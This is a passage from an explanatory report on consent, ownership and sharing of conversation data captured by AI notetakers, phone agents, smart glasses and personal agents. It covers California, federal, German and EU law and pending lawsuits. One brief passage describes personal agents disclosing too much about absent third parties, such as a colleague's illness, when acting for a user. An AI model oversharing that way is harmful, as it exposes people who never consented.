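# Consent, ownership and third-party sharing of conversation data handled by AI agents

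## How AI systems come to hold other people's conversations

Many AI systems now collect conversation data, meaning voices, images and messages, and the transcripts and summaries that software makes from them. AI notetakers record, transcribe and summarise meetings and calls. Other systems answer a company's phone, draft replies to email, or process what a pair of glasses picks up in the street. Usually only one person in the conversation chose the AI system and accepted its terms. Privacy law and privacy theory disagree about whether the others must consent, whether they own or control any part of the record, and who else may receive it.

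The user is the person who switches on or deploys the AI system. Other participants are people who take part in the conversation but did not choose the system. A bystander is someone who is not taking part but is captured by a microphone or camera. A person discussed is someone absent whom the others speak or write about. The provider is the company that runs the AI system and receives the conversation data.

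### One call, step by step

Suppose Ana uses an AI notetaker on a video call with Ben, a coworker. Ben mentions that their colleague Carla has started cancer treatment and will be away until spring. Ana is the user, Ben the other participant and Carla the person discussed. Commercial notetakers work broadly as follows, and several of the details come from the published terms of Otter, a widely used one.

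The notetaker joins the call as an extra attendee, and the meeting platform sends it the audio. The provider then has a recording of Ben's voice, though Ben has seen, at most, an unfamiliar name in the list of attendees. Monge IT Consulting warned in *Watch What You Say in AI-Recorded Meetings* (2025) that the recording also includes conversation before and after the agenda, including personal asides that a human note-taker would leave out.

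Speech recognition software then turns the audio into text. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2025), a survey of AI systems that follow human conversations and offer help in the background, found that most earlier systems transcribe speech before a language model processes it. The provider now holds a recording and a transcript, and the transcript is easier to exploit. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Associated Press that text costs less to store than video and is much easier to search (Bussewitz, 2026, *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use*). Anyone with access can search for "Carla" and find the sentence about her treatment.

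The software must also work out who said what. This is simple when the platform supplies a separate audio stream for each participant, as assumed in *Jarvis* (2026), a paper on an AI agent that speaks up in Zoom discussions. If Ben shares a room and a microphone with two colleagues, the software has to sort the voices by their sound. Many notetakers do this with a voiceprint, a numerical pattern that identifies a person by voice, according to Chris Pluymers, a lawyer whom Bussewitz interviewed. Banks use voiceprints to verify callers, so a stolen one would be useful to a fraudster. If the provider keeps Ben's voiceprint instead of discarding it once the transcript is labelled, it could recognise him next month in a call with somebody else. Plaintiffs suing Otter allege that the company builds speaker profiles, according to the law firm ZwillGen's account of the case.

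Next, a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, condenses the transcript into a summary and a list of tasks, such as Ben taking over Carla's clients while she is in treatment. Many notetakers automatically email the result to everyone invited, including people who didn't attend. If Carla was invited, she also receives this account of her colleagues discussing her illness. The emailed copies are stored outside the provider's systems, so Ana won't remove them by later deleting the notes from her account.

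The provider stores the audio, the transcript, the summary and the metadata, which records who met and when. Otter's *Data retention policy* lets the company keep personal information "for as long as necessary" for its stated purposes, without giving an end date. Ana can open the file and delete it, but Ben and Carla may have no account with the provider. Danielle Kays, a lawyer who represents businesses, told Bussewitz that even a deletion can leave metadata behind, and that metadata alone can expose people. *Who is recording your meetings, and who else can read them* (Heaton, 2026) reports a security researcher's finding that anyone with a free account on tl;dv, a notetaker with more than two million users, could list 181,874 meeting records belonging to 84,312 users. The records contained no audio or transcripts, but they included organisers' email addresses and the codes for joining calls.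 The researcher used such codes to enter two live meetings uninvited.

Subcontractors may hold copies too. Providers commonly rent cloud storage and buy speech recognition or language models from other firms, so Ben's words and Carla's diagnosis can pass through companies neither has heard of. Contracts limit what some of these companies may do with the data. Otter bars its AI suppliers from training their models on customers' data but trains its own models on it, according to *Is Otter a Secure AI Note Taker?*, a page by its competitor Fellow that quotes Otter's May 2025 terms.

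A secondary use is any use of conversation data beyond the service the user asked for, and training is the most common example. Char, another competitor, quotes Otter's privacy policy as covering training on "de-identified" audio and on transcripts that "may contain Personal Information". Otter asks the user to allow human review of a recording by ticking a box after the meeting, and makes that user responsible for getting everyone else's permission, according to eWeek's *Otter.ai Accused of Recording Meeting Participants Without Their Knowledge*. Ana therefore ticks the box on Ben's behalf, and no step in the procedure involves contacting Carla. Removing Ben's account name from the file would also leave Carla's name in it, because Ben said her name aloud. Allyn (2025) reported for NPR that Otter says it de-identifies audio before training, but that the plaintiffs allege this process neither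 removes confidential information nor guarantees anonymity.

People may well accept recording on narrower terms. *AutoMeet* (2025), a trial of automatic meeting minutes in automotive engineering, asked 41 people whether they would accept being recorded if the recording were used for no other purpose and deleted after processing. The average answer was 1.59 on a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no). The sample is small, and the question did not cover a recording that a vendor keeps and learns from, so the result does not show that people would consent to Otter's terms.

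A court can also demand what the provider or the user has stored. Bussewitz reports that in February 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered a criminal defendant to give prosecutors documents he had written for his lawyers, because he had already shared them with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Meeting transcripts raise the same worry. If Carla later sues the company over a dismissal, either side might want the transcript of Ana's call as evidence, and lawyers and a judge would then have it too.

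### Kinds of system and what each captures

Ana's notetaker is at least visible. *Jarvis* relies on the same convention, under which participants consent by joining once the agent's presence is disclosed. The convention fails when a bot joins that nobody in the meeting asked for. Vosburg (2026), in *An Uninvited Guest*, describes a faculty member at Carleton College who learned only from an email that Otter had joined a Google Meet. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers*, advises providers to show a banner before recording starts and to consider letting any participant pause or remove the tool, which would allow Ben to act without Ana's help.

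Other notetakers don't join the meeting. The user installs software that records the audio from the computer's microphone and speakers, so nothing new appears on Ben's attendee list. Nor does a recorder on the desk show up there. In both cases, it is up to the user to tell the others. JotMe, which makes an app for recording and transcribing meetings, tells its users in *Privacy and your data* that informing the room is "your call to make, and usually the right one". Doctors and therapists use similar tools, known as AI scribes, to document appointments. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) quotes an online post by someone whose clinic wanted a signature before recording therapy sessions. The writer was uncomfortable with being recorded and declined.

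When assistants built into meeting and mail platforms, such as Zoom AI Companion and Microsoft Copilot, capture a conversation, no new company is involved at that point because the platform already carries the call or message. But the assistant can create a more lasting record by turning a conversation the platform would only have transmitted into a transcript. An assistant in a mailbox also processes other people's writing just as it does its user's. Zoom and Google Meet notify participants when a meeting is being recorded, though Klosowski told Bussewitz that some meeting software does not make a notetaker's presence clear. People whose emails an assistant summarises receive no comparable notice.

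When a business deploys an AI phone agent to answer its calls, the business is the user and the caller is the other participant. The caller speaks directly to the AI system, and the provider receives the audio because the system has to interpret each sentence before it can reply. A caller can hang up, but someone who needs to cancel a prescription or report a burst pipe may have no other number to ring. Call centres staffed by people also use AI to transcribe and analyse calls, but the caller hears only a person.

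Smart glasses and other wearables can also capture bystanders' conversations. Zhu and Callison-Burch classify these systems by what starts them: some run all the time, some wait for the user to press a button, some process a recording afterwards, and some start by rule, for instance when the user walks into a conference room. Even a button-activated device can capture people nearby before the button is pressed, because it may need the preceding moments to make sense of a request and so keeps a rolling buffer of recent sound or video.

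Makers of continuous assistants also have a reason to store information from conversations. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, Talukder and Haque (2026) tested software that gives its wearer hints of one to three words during a conversation, such as a name the wearer is trying to remember. Only 11.96% of the pauses in their partly synthetic test dialogues called for a hint, but the software had to process the conversation at every pause to find out which. Removing a stored profile of the wearer reduced exact matches with the right hint by 24.7 percentage points. Talukder and Haque supplied these profiles ready-made, but a real product would build them up over many conversations, which include other people.

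A personal agent is an AI system that reads a user's messages and files and acts or writes to others for that user. It can collect other people's conversations without a microphone. Once Ana connects her mailbox, the agent can process everything Ben and Carla have sent her, including messages from years before the agent existed. It also sends information out. For example, an agent asked to find cover for Carla's clients might tell one of them why she is away. Researchers have run experiments on how often agents disclose too much in such situations.

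### How common these systems are

Gallup polling found that 52% of US workers used AI in their role in the second quarter of 2026, and 30% used it at least a few times a week (Kemp, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*). The overall share was up from 45% in an August 2025 survey of 23,068 workers (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*). Voronoi, a data graphics site, reproduces Gallup figures showing that 12% used meeting assistants or transcription tools, 9% used email tools and 61% used chatbots. These percentages must refer to AI users only, because 61% is more than the share of all workers who use AI. If so, about 6% of American workers run a meeting assistant or transcription tool themselves.

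Far more workers sit in meetings with an AI notetaker than use one themselves. KEYT's *AI notetakers have sat in on 1 in 3 US workers' meetings* reports a July 2026 survey of 500 employed Americans, in which 33.4% said that a notetaker had been present in their work meetings and another 22.4% could not say whether anyone had recorded them. Of the 167 who had been in a meeting with a notetaker, 34.7% said that someone always asked permission first. A law firm commissioned the survey, the sample is small, and the question differed from Gallup's, so the two surveys are only roughly comparable at best. We would still expect a gap, because a single user can record everyone in a meeting.

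Sales give some idea of how widely the other systems are used. The research firm Omdia estimates that manufacturers shipped 4.2 million AI glasses worldwide in the first half of 2026, 127% more than a year earlier (EconoTimes, *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds*, 2026). By October there were signs that growth was slowing (KSL, *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*). That month the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, warned that people nearby may not realise what such ordinary-looking glasses are doing, and Norway's government announced that it would propose a temporary ban in places such as parks, beaches and schools. There are fewer public figures for phone agents. Zoom's chief executive said that the number of customers using its Virtual Agent had risen 256% in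 a year (24/7 Wall St., *Zoom Q2 FY2027*, 2026), but without a starting figure, this gives little indication of how many callers now reach a machine.

### Five routes by which an assistant reaches other people

The most systematic account of how this happens is a scoping review, which maps existing research without trying to measure an overall effect. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) started from what they call the single-user assumption: designers build an assistant to serve one owner's memory, permissions and goals, but other people then become involved. They searched five research databases for work published between January 2022 and September 2026 and found 4,086 records, or 3,470 without duplicates. They read 237 in full and kept 48. Citation searches and Google Scholar added ten, for a total of 58 studies, 38 of them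 from 2026.

Qualifying studies involved an assistant built around one user, included at least one other person, and linked that person's involvement to a specific risk. Chen and colleagues counted each link as one "risk instance" and found 118. The original studies gave their own evidence, such as experiments or interviews, for 94 of them and only untested arguments for the other 24. The instances fall into five pathways, illustrated here with examples from Ana's office.

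| Pathway | How another person becomes involved | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared use (direct) | Several people use one assistant, account or chat history | Ben logs in to Ana's account and finds her questions about Carla |
| Interaction across users (direct) | One user's assistant writes to, negotiates with or acts towards other people or their agents | Ana's personal agent emails Ben to arrange cover |
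| Shared infrastructure (direct) | Separate users depend on the same memory, cache or model behind the scenes | Text from Ana's session surfaces in a stranger's |
| Information (indirect) | The user's files and messages describe someone who does not use the assistant | Ana's mailbox contains Carla's sick note |
| Sensing (indirect) | A microphone or camera captures people who do not operate the assistant | Ana's notetaker records Ben |

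Chen and colleagues classify people in a meeting with a notetaker under sensing, so Ben counts as indirectly involved even though he talks throughout the call. Of their 123 codings of additional people, 100 were direct and 23 indirect. Of the indirect codings, 15 were under sensing and only eight under information, the category Carla belongs to. Researchers have mostly studied people who use or deal with the assistant, and those people have some chance of noticing it. Chen and colleagues caution that the counts reflect what researchers have studied, not how often harm occurs. They also left out legal cases and industry reports, which contain much of the dispute over notetakers.

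Studies had built or tested a remedy for only 32 of the 118 instances of risk. They had proposed one for another 70, and the review found none for the remaining 16. Working prototypes meant to give affected people some control mostly reduce what the device takes in, for example by filtering out the voices of incidental speakers or cropping video frames before upload. Real-time consent, opt-outs for bystanders and notices about how long data will last were still proposals.

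### The basic legal ideas

Two bodies of law are relevant to Ana's call. Data protection law governs what organisations do with information about people, and recording law governs capturing a conversation.

Personal data is information about a person who can be identified from it. A University of Oxford privacy notice for AI tools in its meetings uses much the same definition. The definition does not depend on who spoke, so Ben's sentence about Carla's treatment is Carla's personal data. European law gives it extra protection because it concerns her health. The sentence is also Ben's personal data because it records his words and voice. One line of a transcript can therefore be the personal data of two people, and one may want it kept while the other wants it deleted.

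European law distinguishes two roles for organisations that handle such data. The controller decides why and how to use the data, and the processor handles it on the controller's instructions. Oxford names itself as the controller for the meetings its notice covers. In the example, Ana's employer would normally be the controller and the notetaker's provider the processor, but a provider that trains its own models on the call is using it for its own purpose and becomes a controller for that use. The law requires a contract that binds the processor to the controller's instructions. JotMe offers such a contract, its data processing agreement, only to enterprise customers paying more than $50,000 a year, so a freelancer who records clients with JotMe would not have one.

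Some American states have separate rules for voiceprints. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires anyone who collects a voiceprint to give written notice and get informed consent first, and to have a schedule for destroying it. Pluymers told Bussewitz that most companies using notetakers have none of this in place.

Recording laws differ in whose consent they require. US federal law follows one-party consent, which requires only one participant to agree, so Ana's own consent is enough. California and a minority of other states require all-party consent for many conversations, so Ben must agree too. Lawsuits over notetakers and phone agents also raise the question of whether the provider is merely Ana's tool or an outsider listening in. Neither rule requires anyone to ask Carla, because she was not on the call.

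## The view that everyone recorded must agree

Supporters of all-party consent hold that nobody should record a conversation, or let a company's software record it, until every participant has agreed. On this view, Ana needs Ben's agreement before she switches on her notetaker. But the law usually lets her tell a friend what Ben said, so supporters have to explain why recording him is worse than repeating his words from memory.

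### Why a recording differs from a retelling

Consumer Action, the Consumer Federation of California and the privacy research centre EPIC (2020) made this case to the California Supreme Court in their *Application to File Amicus Curiae Brief and Brief of Amici Curiae*. They argued that "consent to participate in a call is inherent in carrying out a call", but that consent to record it is not. They drew on the privacy scholar Alan Westin, who wrote in 1966 that people who reveal something to one person for one purpose have not agreed to its general circulation or to other uses. Training a model on Ben's words would be one of those other uses.

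They also gave practical reasons. Someone can replay a recording to a new audience, and even the original listener may notice details they missed the first time, such as financial information. People who don't know about a recording can't decide what to say or whether to hang up. Had Ben known about the notetaker, he might have said only that Carla would be away until spring.

The best-known legal statement of the argument is the California Supreme Court's decision in *Ribas v. Clark* (1985). A woman who had gone through her divorce without a lawyer telephoned her former husband and asked Joan Clark to listen on an extension. Clark later testified at an arbitration hearing that she had heard him admit to keeping his wife from getting a lawyer. The former husband sued Clark. The court, taking his allegations as true at that early stage, held that listening in this way broke California's wiretap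 law even though Clark had used only an ordinary telephone.

The court accepted that anyone who confides in another person risks betrayal, but it distinguished repeating a conversation later from its "simultaneous dissemination to an unannounced second auditor", which denies the speaker control over who hears the words first-hand. It took the distinction from the California Court of Appeal's *Warden v. Kahn* (1979), a case about a client who allegedly taped his lawyer. The *Warden* judges reasoned that a retelling comes after the event, is probably incomplete, and persuades people only as far as they trust the teller.

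The court's wording covers machine listeners, because it said that the second auditor could be "a person or mechanical device". It also imagined someone evading the ban on taping by having a secretary secretly transcribe a call over an extension, which is close to what a hidden notetaker does. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes *Chamberlain v. Granola*, a lawsuit filed in July 2026. The plaintiff alleges that Granola's notetaking app secretly intercepted her Teams or Zoom conversations without joining as a visible bot. If that is true, Granola's software was almost literally an unannounced second auditor.

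The reasoning applies less evenly across tools. Clark understood what she heard and could repeat it. A tape recorder can't understand speech, but it keeps the exact words for people to hear later. A notetaker also makes those words searchable, so the argument applies more strongly to it than to Clark. The same court, in *Smith v. LoanMe, Inc.* (2021), quoted Justice Harlan's observation that "much off-hand exchange is easily forgotten" and that speakers rely on this. They can still rely on it when software captions a call live and discards each line, so Ben has much less to complain about in that case, provided nobody can retrieve the text.

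*Ribas* also concerned a secret listener. If the notetaker announces itself before anyone speaks and Ben can leave, he has regained much of his control over who hears him. To justify giving him a veto as well, one must argue that he shouldn't have to choose between the meeting and his privacy. EPIC and the two consumer groups argue this when they say that a choice is coerced if people can use a service only by accepting its data collection. Their argument is also a problem for their own rule, because an employee who must attend a meeting can't easily refuse the recording either. It also matters how people actually respond to notices.

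In a case about undercover reporters, Justice Werdegar of the California Supreme Court wrote that workers keep some expectation of privacy against secret taping even where co-workers might overhear them, according to the American Journalism Review's *The Press & the Law*.

### What the laws require

California's rule is spread across several sections of its Penal Code. Section 631 makes it a crime to tap a line, to read or try to learn the contents of a message in transit without the consent of all parties, or to use anything learned that way. It covers texts and emails as well as calls, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. As the court observed in *Ribas*, the section doesn't punish a participant for recording, so a claim under it over Ana's notetaker depends on whether courts treat the provider as an outsider.

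Section 632 also applies to participants, whether they talk in person or by telephone. A person violates it by intentionally using a device to record or eavesdrop on a confidential communication without the consent of all parties. A communication is confidential if the circumstances reasonably indicate that any party wants to keep it among the parties. It is not confidential if the parties may reasonably expect someone to overhear or record it. A clear notice at the start of Ana's call could therefore take the conversation outside section 632, even if Ben disliked it. In this respect the law protects him less than the view that everyone recorded must agree, which would still require his consent. The penalty for a first violation is a fine of up to $2,500, imprisonment or both.

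Section 632.7 covers calls involving a cellular or cordless phone, whether or not they are confidential. In *Smith v. LoanMe*, a lender called a borrower's number, her husband said she was not at home, and the call ended after 18 seconds. The lender recorded the call and sounded a beep three seconds in. The California Supreme Court held that the section applies to participants as well as eavesdroppers, and sent the case back without deciding whether the beep had been enough to obtain consent. The Reporters Committee cites a 2020 appellate decision under which recording even one side of a call could break the law.

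The main threat to companies is civil suits. Section 637.2 lets people claim at least $5,000 per violation without proving harm, according to the National Law Review's *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025). The sum was $3,000 at the time of *Ribas*. Ribas could seek only that amount because his only actual injury came from Clark's testimony, and California shields witnesses from suits over their testimony.

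German law is stricter. Section 201 of the Criminal Code, as translated in the University of Kassel's *Criminal Code*, punishes anyone who records another person's non-public speech without authority with up to three years in prison or a fine. It also punishes passing the recording to a third party. The law firm Cross Channel Lawyers, in *Recording phone or video calls without all-party consent is a criminal offence*, stresses that the ban covers open as well as secret recording. So Ben's agreement would protect Ana in Berlin, but a visible bot in the attendee list would not by itself be enough.

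Article 5 of the EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive, *Confidentiality of the communications*, requires member states to prohibit listening, tapping and storage "by persons other than users, without the consent of the users concerned". "Users" here means the people communicating, so an outsider needs consent from both Ana and Ben. The article does not stop Ana from recording Ben herself. National laws such as Germany's, and general data protection law, cover that case.

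Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires a person's consent to collect their voiceprint. Loevy & Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026), filed against a maker of voice software, quotes the legislature's reason, which is that biometric identifiers are "biologically unique to the individual", who has "no recourse" once they are compromised. Ben can't change his voice the way a bank can change his card number. A company must therefore state in writing why it is collecting his voiceprint and how long it will keep it, and get a written release from him, which Ana can't sign on his behalf. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy* describes an earlier complaint that made this point against a notetaker, alleging that Fireflies stored the voiceprints of people who never had an account with it.

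*Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent* (Richards, 2026) summarises a complaint that two people filed in federal court in California on September 25, 2026. They allege that Zoom's AI Companion tells speakers apart by comparing numerical profiles of their voices, that these profiles are voiceprints, and that Zoom left meeting hosts to obtain consent. They also allege that Zoom had no adequate schedule for deleting the data and passed it to other companies. They seek $5,000 for each intentional or reckless violation and $1,000 for each negligent one.

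The plaintiffs say they tested the software by recording a meeting in which guests without Zoom accounts saw only a pop-up announcing that AI Companion was on. They then gave the audio to Scribe, a Zoom developer tool that reportedly uses the same technology, along with short unlabelled samples of the speakers' voices. Scribe allegedly matched each sample to the right person throughout the meeting. If they are right, the software can identify voices as well as tell speakers apart. But the plaintiffs supplied the samples, so the test doesn't establish that Zoom keeps profiles of guests after a meeting. No court has ruled on these allegations.

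### The person who cannot be asked

Carla would be no better off even if everyone complied perfectly with all these laws. The problem is older than AI notetakers. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Van Hoboken and colleagues, 2017), a study for the European Parliament, gives an example. Alice and Bob use the same email provider, and both have agreed to let it analyse their messages for targeted marketing. Alice sends Bob a message full of details about Carol. The provider analyses it and learns a great deal about Carol, who has not agreed to any of this. The study concludes that the provider has invaded Carol's privacy, even though everyone in the conversation consented.

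A defender of all-party consent can answer that the right in *Ribas* belongs to speakers, that Carla never controlled what her colleagues said about her, and that Ben's right to refuse may protect her indirectly. This is a fair account of the right's origin, but it implies that all-party consent can't protect privacy on its own. Ben may not mind a recording that contains nothing sensitive about himself.

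Extending the consent requirement to everyone mentioned would not help either. Ana would have to tell Carla that the team was about to discuss her, then wait for an answer. An employee reporting harassment would need the harasser's permission to have the report transcribed. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues favoured limiting what the participants' consent can achieve. They endorsed a proposal by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, that processing based on such consent must not adversely affect the rights of other people whose data the communication contains. Under that rule, Ana and Ben could agree to a summary for their own use, but their agreement would not allow the provider to exploit Carla's diagnosis.

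The study assessed a draft ePrivacy Regulation meant to replace the 2002 directive, but the EU never adopted it. In February 2025, after years without agreement, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the draft. The directive remained in place. It protects the people communicating but has no equivalent clause for the people they discuss.

### What a refusal costs the others

Critics object that all-party consent lets one person out of ten deprive the other nine of a record. The court in *Smith v. LoanMe* answered a similar complaint by saying that a company that wants to record a call can simply ask for permission. That reply works for notetakers, because if Ben refuses, the meeting can still go ahead and Ana can take notes by hand. It works badly for an AI phone agent, which has to process the caller's speech to answer at all. If the caller refuses, the business must offer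 a person instead or lose the call.

It also works badly for minor processing that hardly anyone minds. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues saw no need for Alice to ask Bob before she searches her inbox for his emails, or has software translate his French phone calls as he speaks. They suggested a household exception for processing that one participant specifically requests, provided that it does not disproportionately affect the other participants' rights and the provider does not reuse the data for other purposes. The exception would remove the most trivial vetoes. But by the same logic, a notetaker that only summarised a call for Ana might not need Ben's consent either. Accepting the exception therefore means starting to treat reuse of the data as more important than its capture.

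When someone refuses to be recorded, a person with a disability can lose an aid. Section 632 exempts hearing aids and similar devices that let people with impaired hearing hear ordinarily audible sounds. A stored transcript for someone with a poor memory goes well beyond that exemption. In *Warden*, the client was blind, and his side argued that a ban on taping would deny blind people equal protection of the laws. The judges replied that he could record with his lawyer's consent, or where the lawyer had reason to expect it. This leaves the disabled person to ask, perhaps to disclose the disability, and to accept the answer. Lawmakers could exempt live captions that leave no record with little effect on other speakers. Stored transcripts are harder to exempt because they create the risk the rule exists to prevent.

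Requiring everyone's agreement does the most serious harm to people who need proof. Section 632 generally makes an unlawful recording inadmissible as evidence. California lets a participant record to obtain evidence of certain crimes by another participant, and EPIC and the two consumer groups describe a narrow 2017 exception for domestic violence. But an employee whose manager makes an unlawful threat that is not one of California's listed crimes cannot use either exception. German law has an exception for overriding public interests, but in the text published by Lewik it covers making the contents of a conversation public.

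Defenders reply that the victim can still testify. But *Warden* counted among speakers' protections the fact that a retelling's force depends on the teller's credibility. That protection harms a victim whom nobody believes. The former wife in *Ribas* had asked Clark to listen to her former husband, who, by Clark's account, admitted keeping her from a lawyer. Without Clark, she would have had only her word against his. The arbitrator heard Clark and still ruled for the husband.

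## The view that one participant's permission is enough

People who hold this view point out that Ana doesn't need Ben's permission to listen to him, remember what he says, write it down, or ask an assistant to write it down for her. They see an AI notetaker as a better way of doing the same things. In their view, Ben can choose not to tell Ana something he wants kept out of her records, or ask her to leave it out, but he can't veto how she remembers a conversation she took part in.

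### The federal rule and the speaker's risk

American federal law takes this position. *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), at 18 U.S.C. 2511(2)(d), allows a private person to intercept a communication if that person is a party to it or if one of the parties has given prior consent. Ana may therefore record her own call or permit someone else to record it, but not if her purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong).

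The consent must come from someone who is in the conversation. *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, describes how Otter, once a user has given it access to a calendar, joins even meetings the user has declined. A user who skipped a meeting is not a party to it, so their consent would not make the recording lawful.

The best-known defence of the idea behind the rule is the U.S. Supreme Court's lead opinion in *United States v. White* (1971). An informer, Harvey Jackson, carried a hidden radio transmitter that let government agents listen while he talked with James White, a narcotics suspect, in a restaurant, Jackson's car and other places. Prosecutors could not find Jackson for the trial, so the agents testified to what they had heard, and the jury convicted White. The Court had to decide whether the agents had needed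 a warrant under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches.

Justice Byron White, who shared the defendant's surname, wrote that they had not. Four years earlier, in *Katz v. United States*, he had said that a person who speaks to another "takes all the risks ordinarily inherent in so doing". His 1971 opinion applied that idea to electronic surveillance. He reasoned that if the speaker has no protection when an undercover agent writes down a conversation and testifies about it without a warrant, he should have none when the agent records or transmits it. He called it "only speculation" that the speaker would talk differently if he thought an informer might also be carrying a transmitter. He added that a recording is often more reliable than the agent's memory.

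The argument applies easily to Ana's call. Ben already runs the risk that she will repeat his remark about Carla. A notetaker lets her repeat it accurately, and it is hard to see why Ben should have a right to rely on her forgetting what he said.

However, the opinion has less legal authority than its fame suggests. Only four of the nine justices signed it. Time's *Third Party Snooping* reported that Justice Hugo Black voted with them because he thought the Fourth Amendment "simply does not apply to eavesdropping". The case also concerned only what the Constitution forbids the police to do, so it doesn't stop a state such as California from giving speakers more protection.

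Justice Harlan, dissenting, objected that the risks people run when they speak depend largely on what the law allows, so judges must ask whether society should impose those risks rather than take them as given. He would also have required a warrant when an informer transmits a conversation to outsiders, which he thought harmed privacy more than an informer's own recorder. By that standard, a recorder on Ana's desk is easier to defend than a notetaker that streams the call to its provider, although the stream goes to software rather than a detective.

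### What a veto would take away

Like California law, federal law makes an exception for hearing aids. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the wiretap chapter exclude devices that correct "subnormal hearing to not better than normal". Such a device lets its wearer hear only what everyone else in the room can already hear, and the same reasoning supports live captions and live translation.

Memory aids are a harder case. Software that supplies a forgotten name brings its user up to normal, but a full transcript goes further, because hardly anyone remembers an hour of talk word for word. A defender can reply that a person with memory loss doesn't know in advance which sentence she will need, so she has to store more than other people remember to end up with as much. That is a good argument for letting her keep a transcript, but it doesn't justify the provider using the transcript for anything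 else.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner took apart a pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses and published a mostly critical report in September 2026, but accepted part of the accessibility argument. According to the trade news site PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026), the commissioner found that visually impaired wearers' interest in finding their way, identifying objects and taking part in social life may outweigh a bystander's objection. People nearby can often recognise these wearers by a cane, a guide dog or an armband. The commissioner wanted this decided case by case, so a blind wearer can't be sure before going out whether their interest will outweigh an objection.

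European regulators have made a similar case for translation. In joint advice on the ePrivacy Regulation, which the EU later abandoned, they wanted an exemption for services that one person explicitly requests, such as translation, text-to-speech and virtual assistants, whether for work or private life. The legal scholar Bart van de Sloot quotes this advice in *Home is where the heart is* (2023).

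The most serious objection to all-party consent is that people may need a recording as proof of what was said. Justice White added that a recording makes it less likely that threats will suppress evidence or that cross-examination will confuse it. He was writing about informers, but an employee who fears her manager has the same problem.

*František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, concerned a home security camera. Unknown people had attacked Ryneš's family for several years and broken the windows of their home, so he put a camera under the eaves on 5 October 2007. Within two days someone shot out a window with a catapult, and the footage made it possible to identify two suspects. One of them asked the Czech data protection office whether the camera was lawful. The office found that Ryneš had broken the law, partly because he had filmed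 people in the street without informing them or getting their consent.

Neither argument justifies every recording. Ryneš had a specific reason to film, but a notetaker that joins all of Ana's meetings collects evidence against people she has no reason to suspect. One-party consent also lets the manager secretly record the employee.

### Europe's household exemption

Ryneš argued that his camera was a private matter. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". This exemption, in Article 2(2)(c), is the nearest European counterpart to the one-party rule. It dates from a 1995 directive, and van de Sloot traces two reasons for it. The European Commission thought that purely private use was unlikely to invade anyone's privacy, and it regarded household activities as part of the private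 life the law was meant to protect. The Commission's first example was an electronic diary, which may well contain other people's secrets.

The EU court narrowed the exemption in two steps. The first concerned Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish parish volunteer who built web pages about herself and 18 colleagues. She mentioned that one colleague had hurt her foot and was working part-time on medical grounds. The authorities fined her about €450. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003), the court ruled that the pages contained health data and were not a purely personal activity. The court reasoned, in a passage van de Sloot quotes, that publication on the internet gave access to "an indefinite number of people".

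In *Ryneš*, the exemption did not apply because of where the data came from. The CJEU stressed the word "purely" and held that a camera covering even part of a public space falls outside the exemption because it is directed outwards from the private setting. Letters and address books stay exempt even if they "incidentally" concern other people's private lives. Van de Sloot finds it odd that someone who accidentally films a neighbour walking past must comply with data protection law, but may email a friend a detailed account of how the neighbour limped by after an operation.

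Both rulings interpreted the 1995 directive, but the GDPR keeps the same wording. *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities*, an explanatory note to the GDPR, adds that the activity must have no connection to professional or commercial activity. Ana's possible uses therefore divide roughly as follows.

| What Ana does | Exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes a call with her sister about Carla's illness and keeps the file on her own laptop | Probably | It resembles a letter that incidentally concerns Carla |
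| Posts that transcript on a public web page | No | Anyone can read it, as with Lindqvist's pages |
| Records the call with Ben to plan cover for Carla | No | The call is part of her work |
| Films a street with smart glasses on holiday | Disputed | The purpose is private, but the place is public |
| Lets a provider train its models on the call with her sister | No, on the Hamburg commissioner's reasoning | The data also serves the company's own purpose |

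The law firm Noerr's *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces* argues that the holiday film should be exempt because Article 2(2)(c) refers to the kind of activity, not its location, and because *Ryneš* concerned a fixed camera that recorded one area continuously. Noerr reports that Sweden's regulator treats the glasses much like phones and generally permits filming in public. According to MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026), the Hamburg commissioner reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that wearers may "generally" not record people beyond close family and friends. Noerr is right that occasional filming differs from constant surveillance of a pavement, but its argument relies on the wearer's private purpose and doesn't account for the company's purposes when the glasses send it strangers' voices.

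Even without the exemption, Ana does not necessarily need Ben's consent. The CJEU said that Ryneš's interest in protecting his family and property could still count in his favour, and Ana's employer could likewise claim a legitimate interest in having a record of the call. The employer would have to tell Ben about the recording and weigh his interests against its own.

The exemption removes only Ana's duties under data protection law and does not give her permission to record. If she secretly taped her sister in Berlin, the German Criminal Code would still apply. The GDPR also still applies to the company that supplies the software, but van de Sloot points out that a provider that only stores a private user's file is a processor without a controller. People exercise most of their data protection rights against controllers, so Carla might have nobody to send a deletion request to.

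### Who has to tell the others

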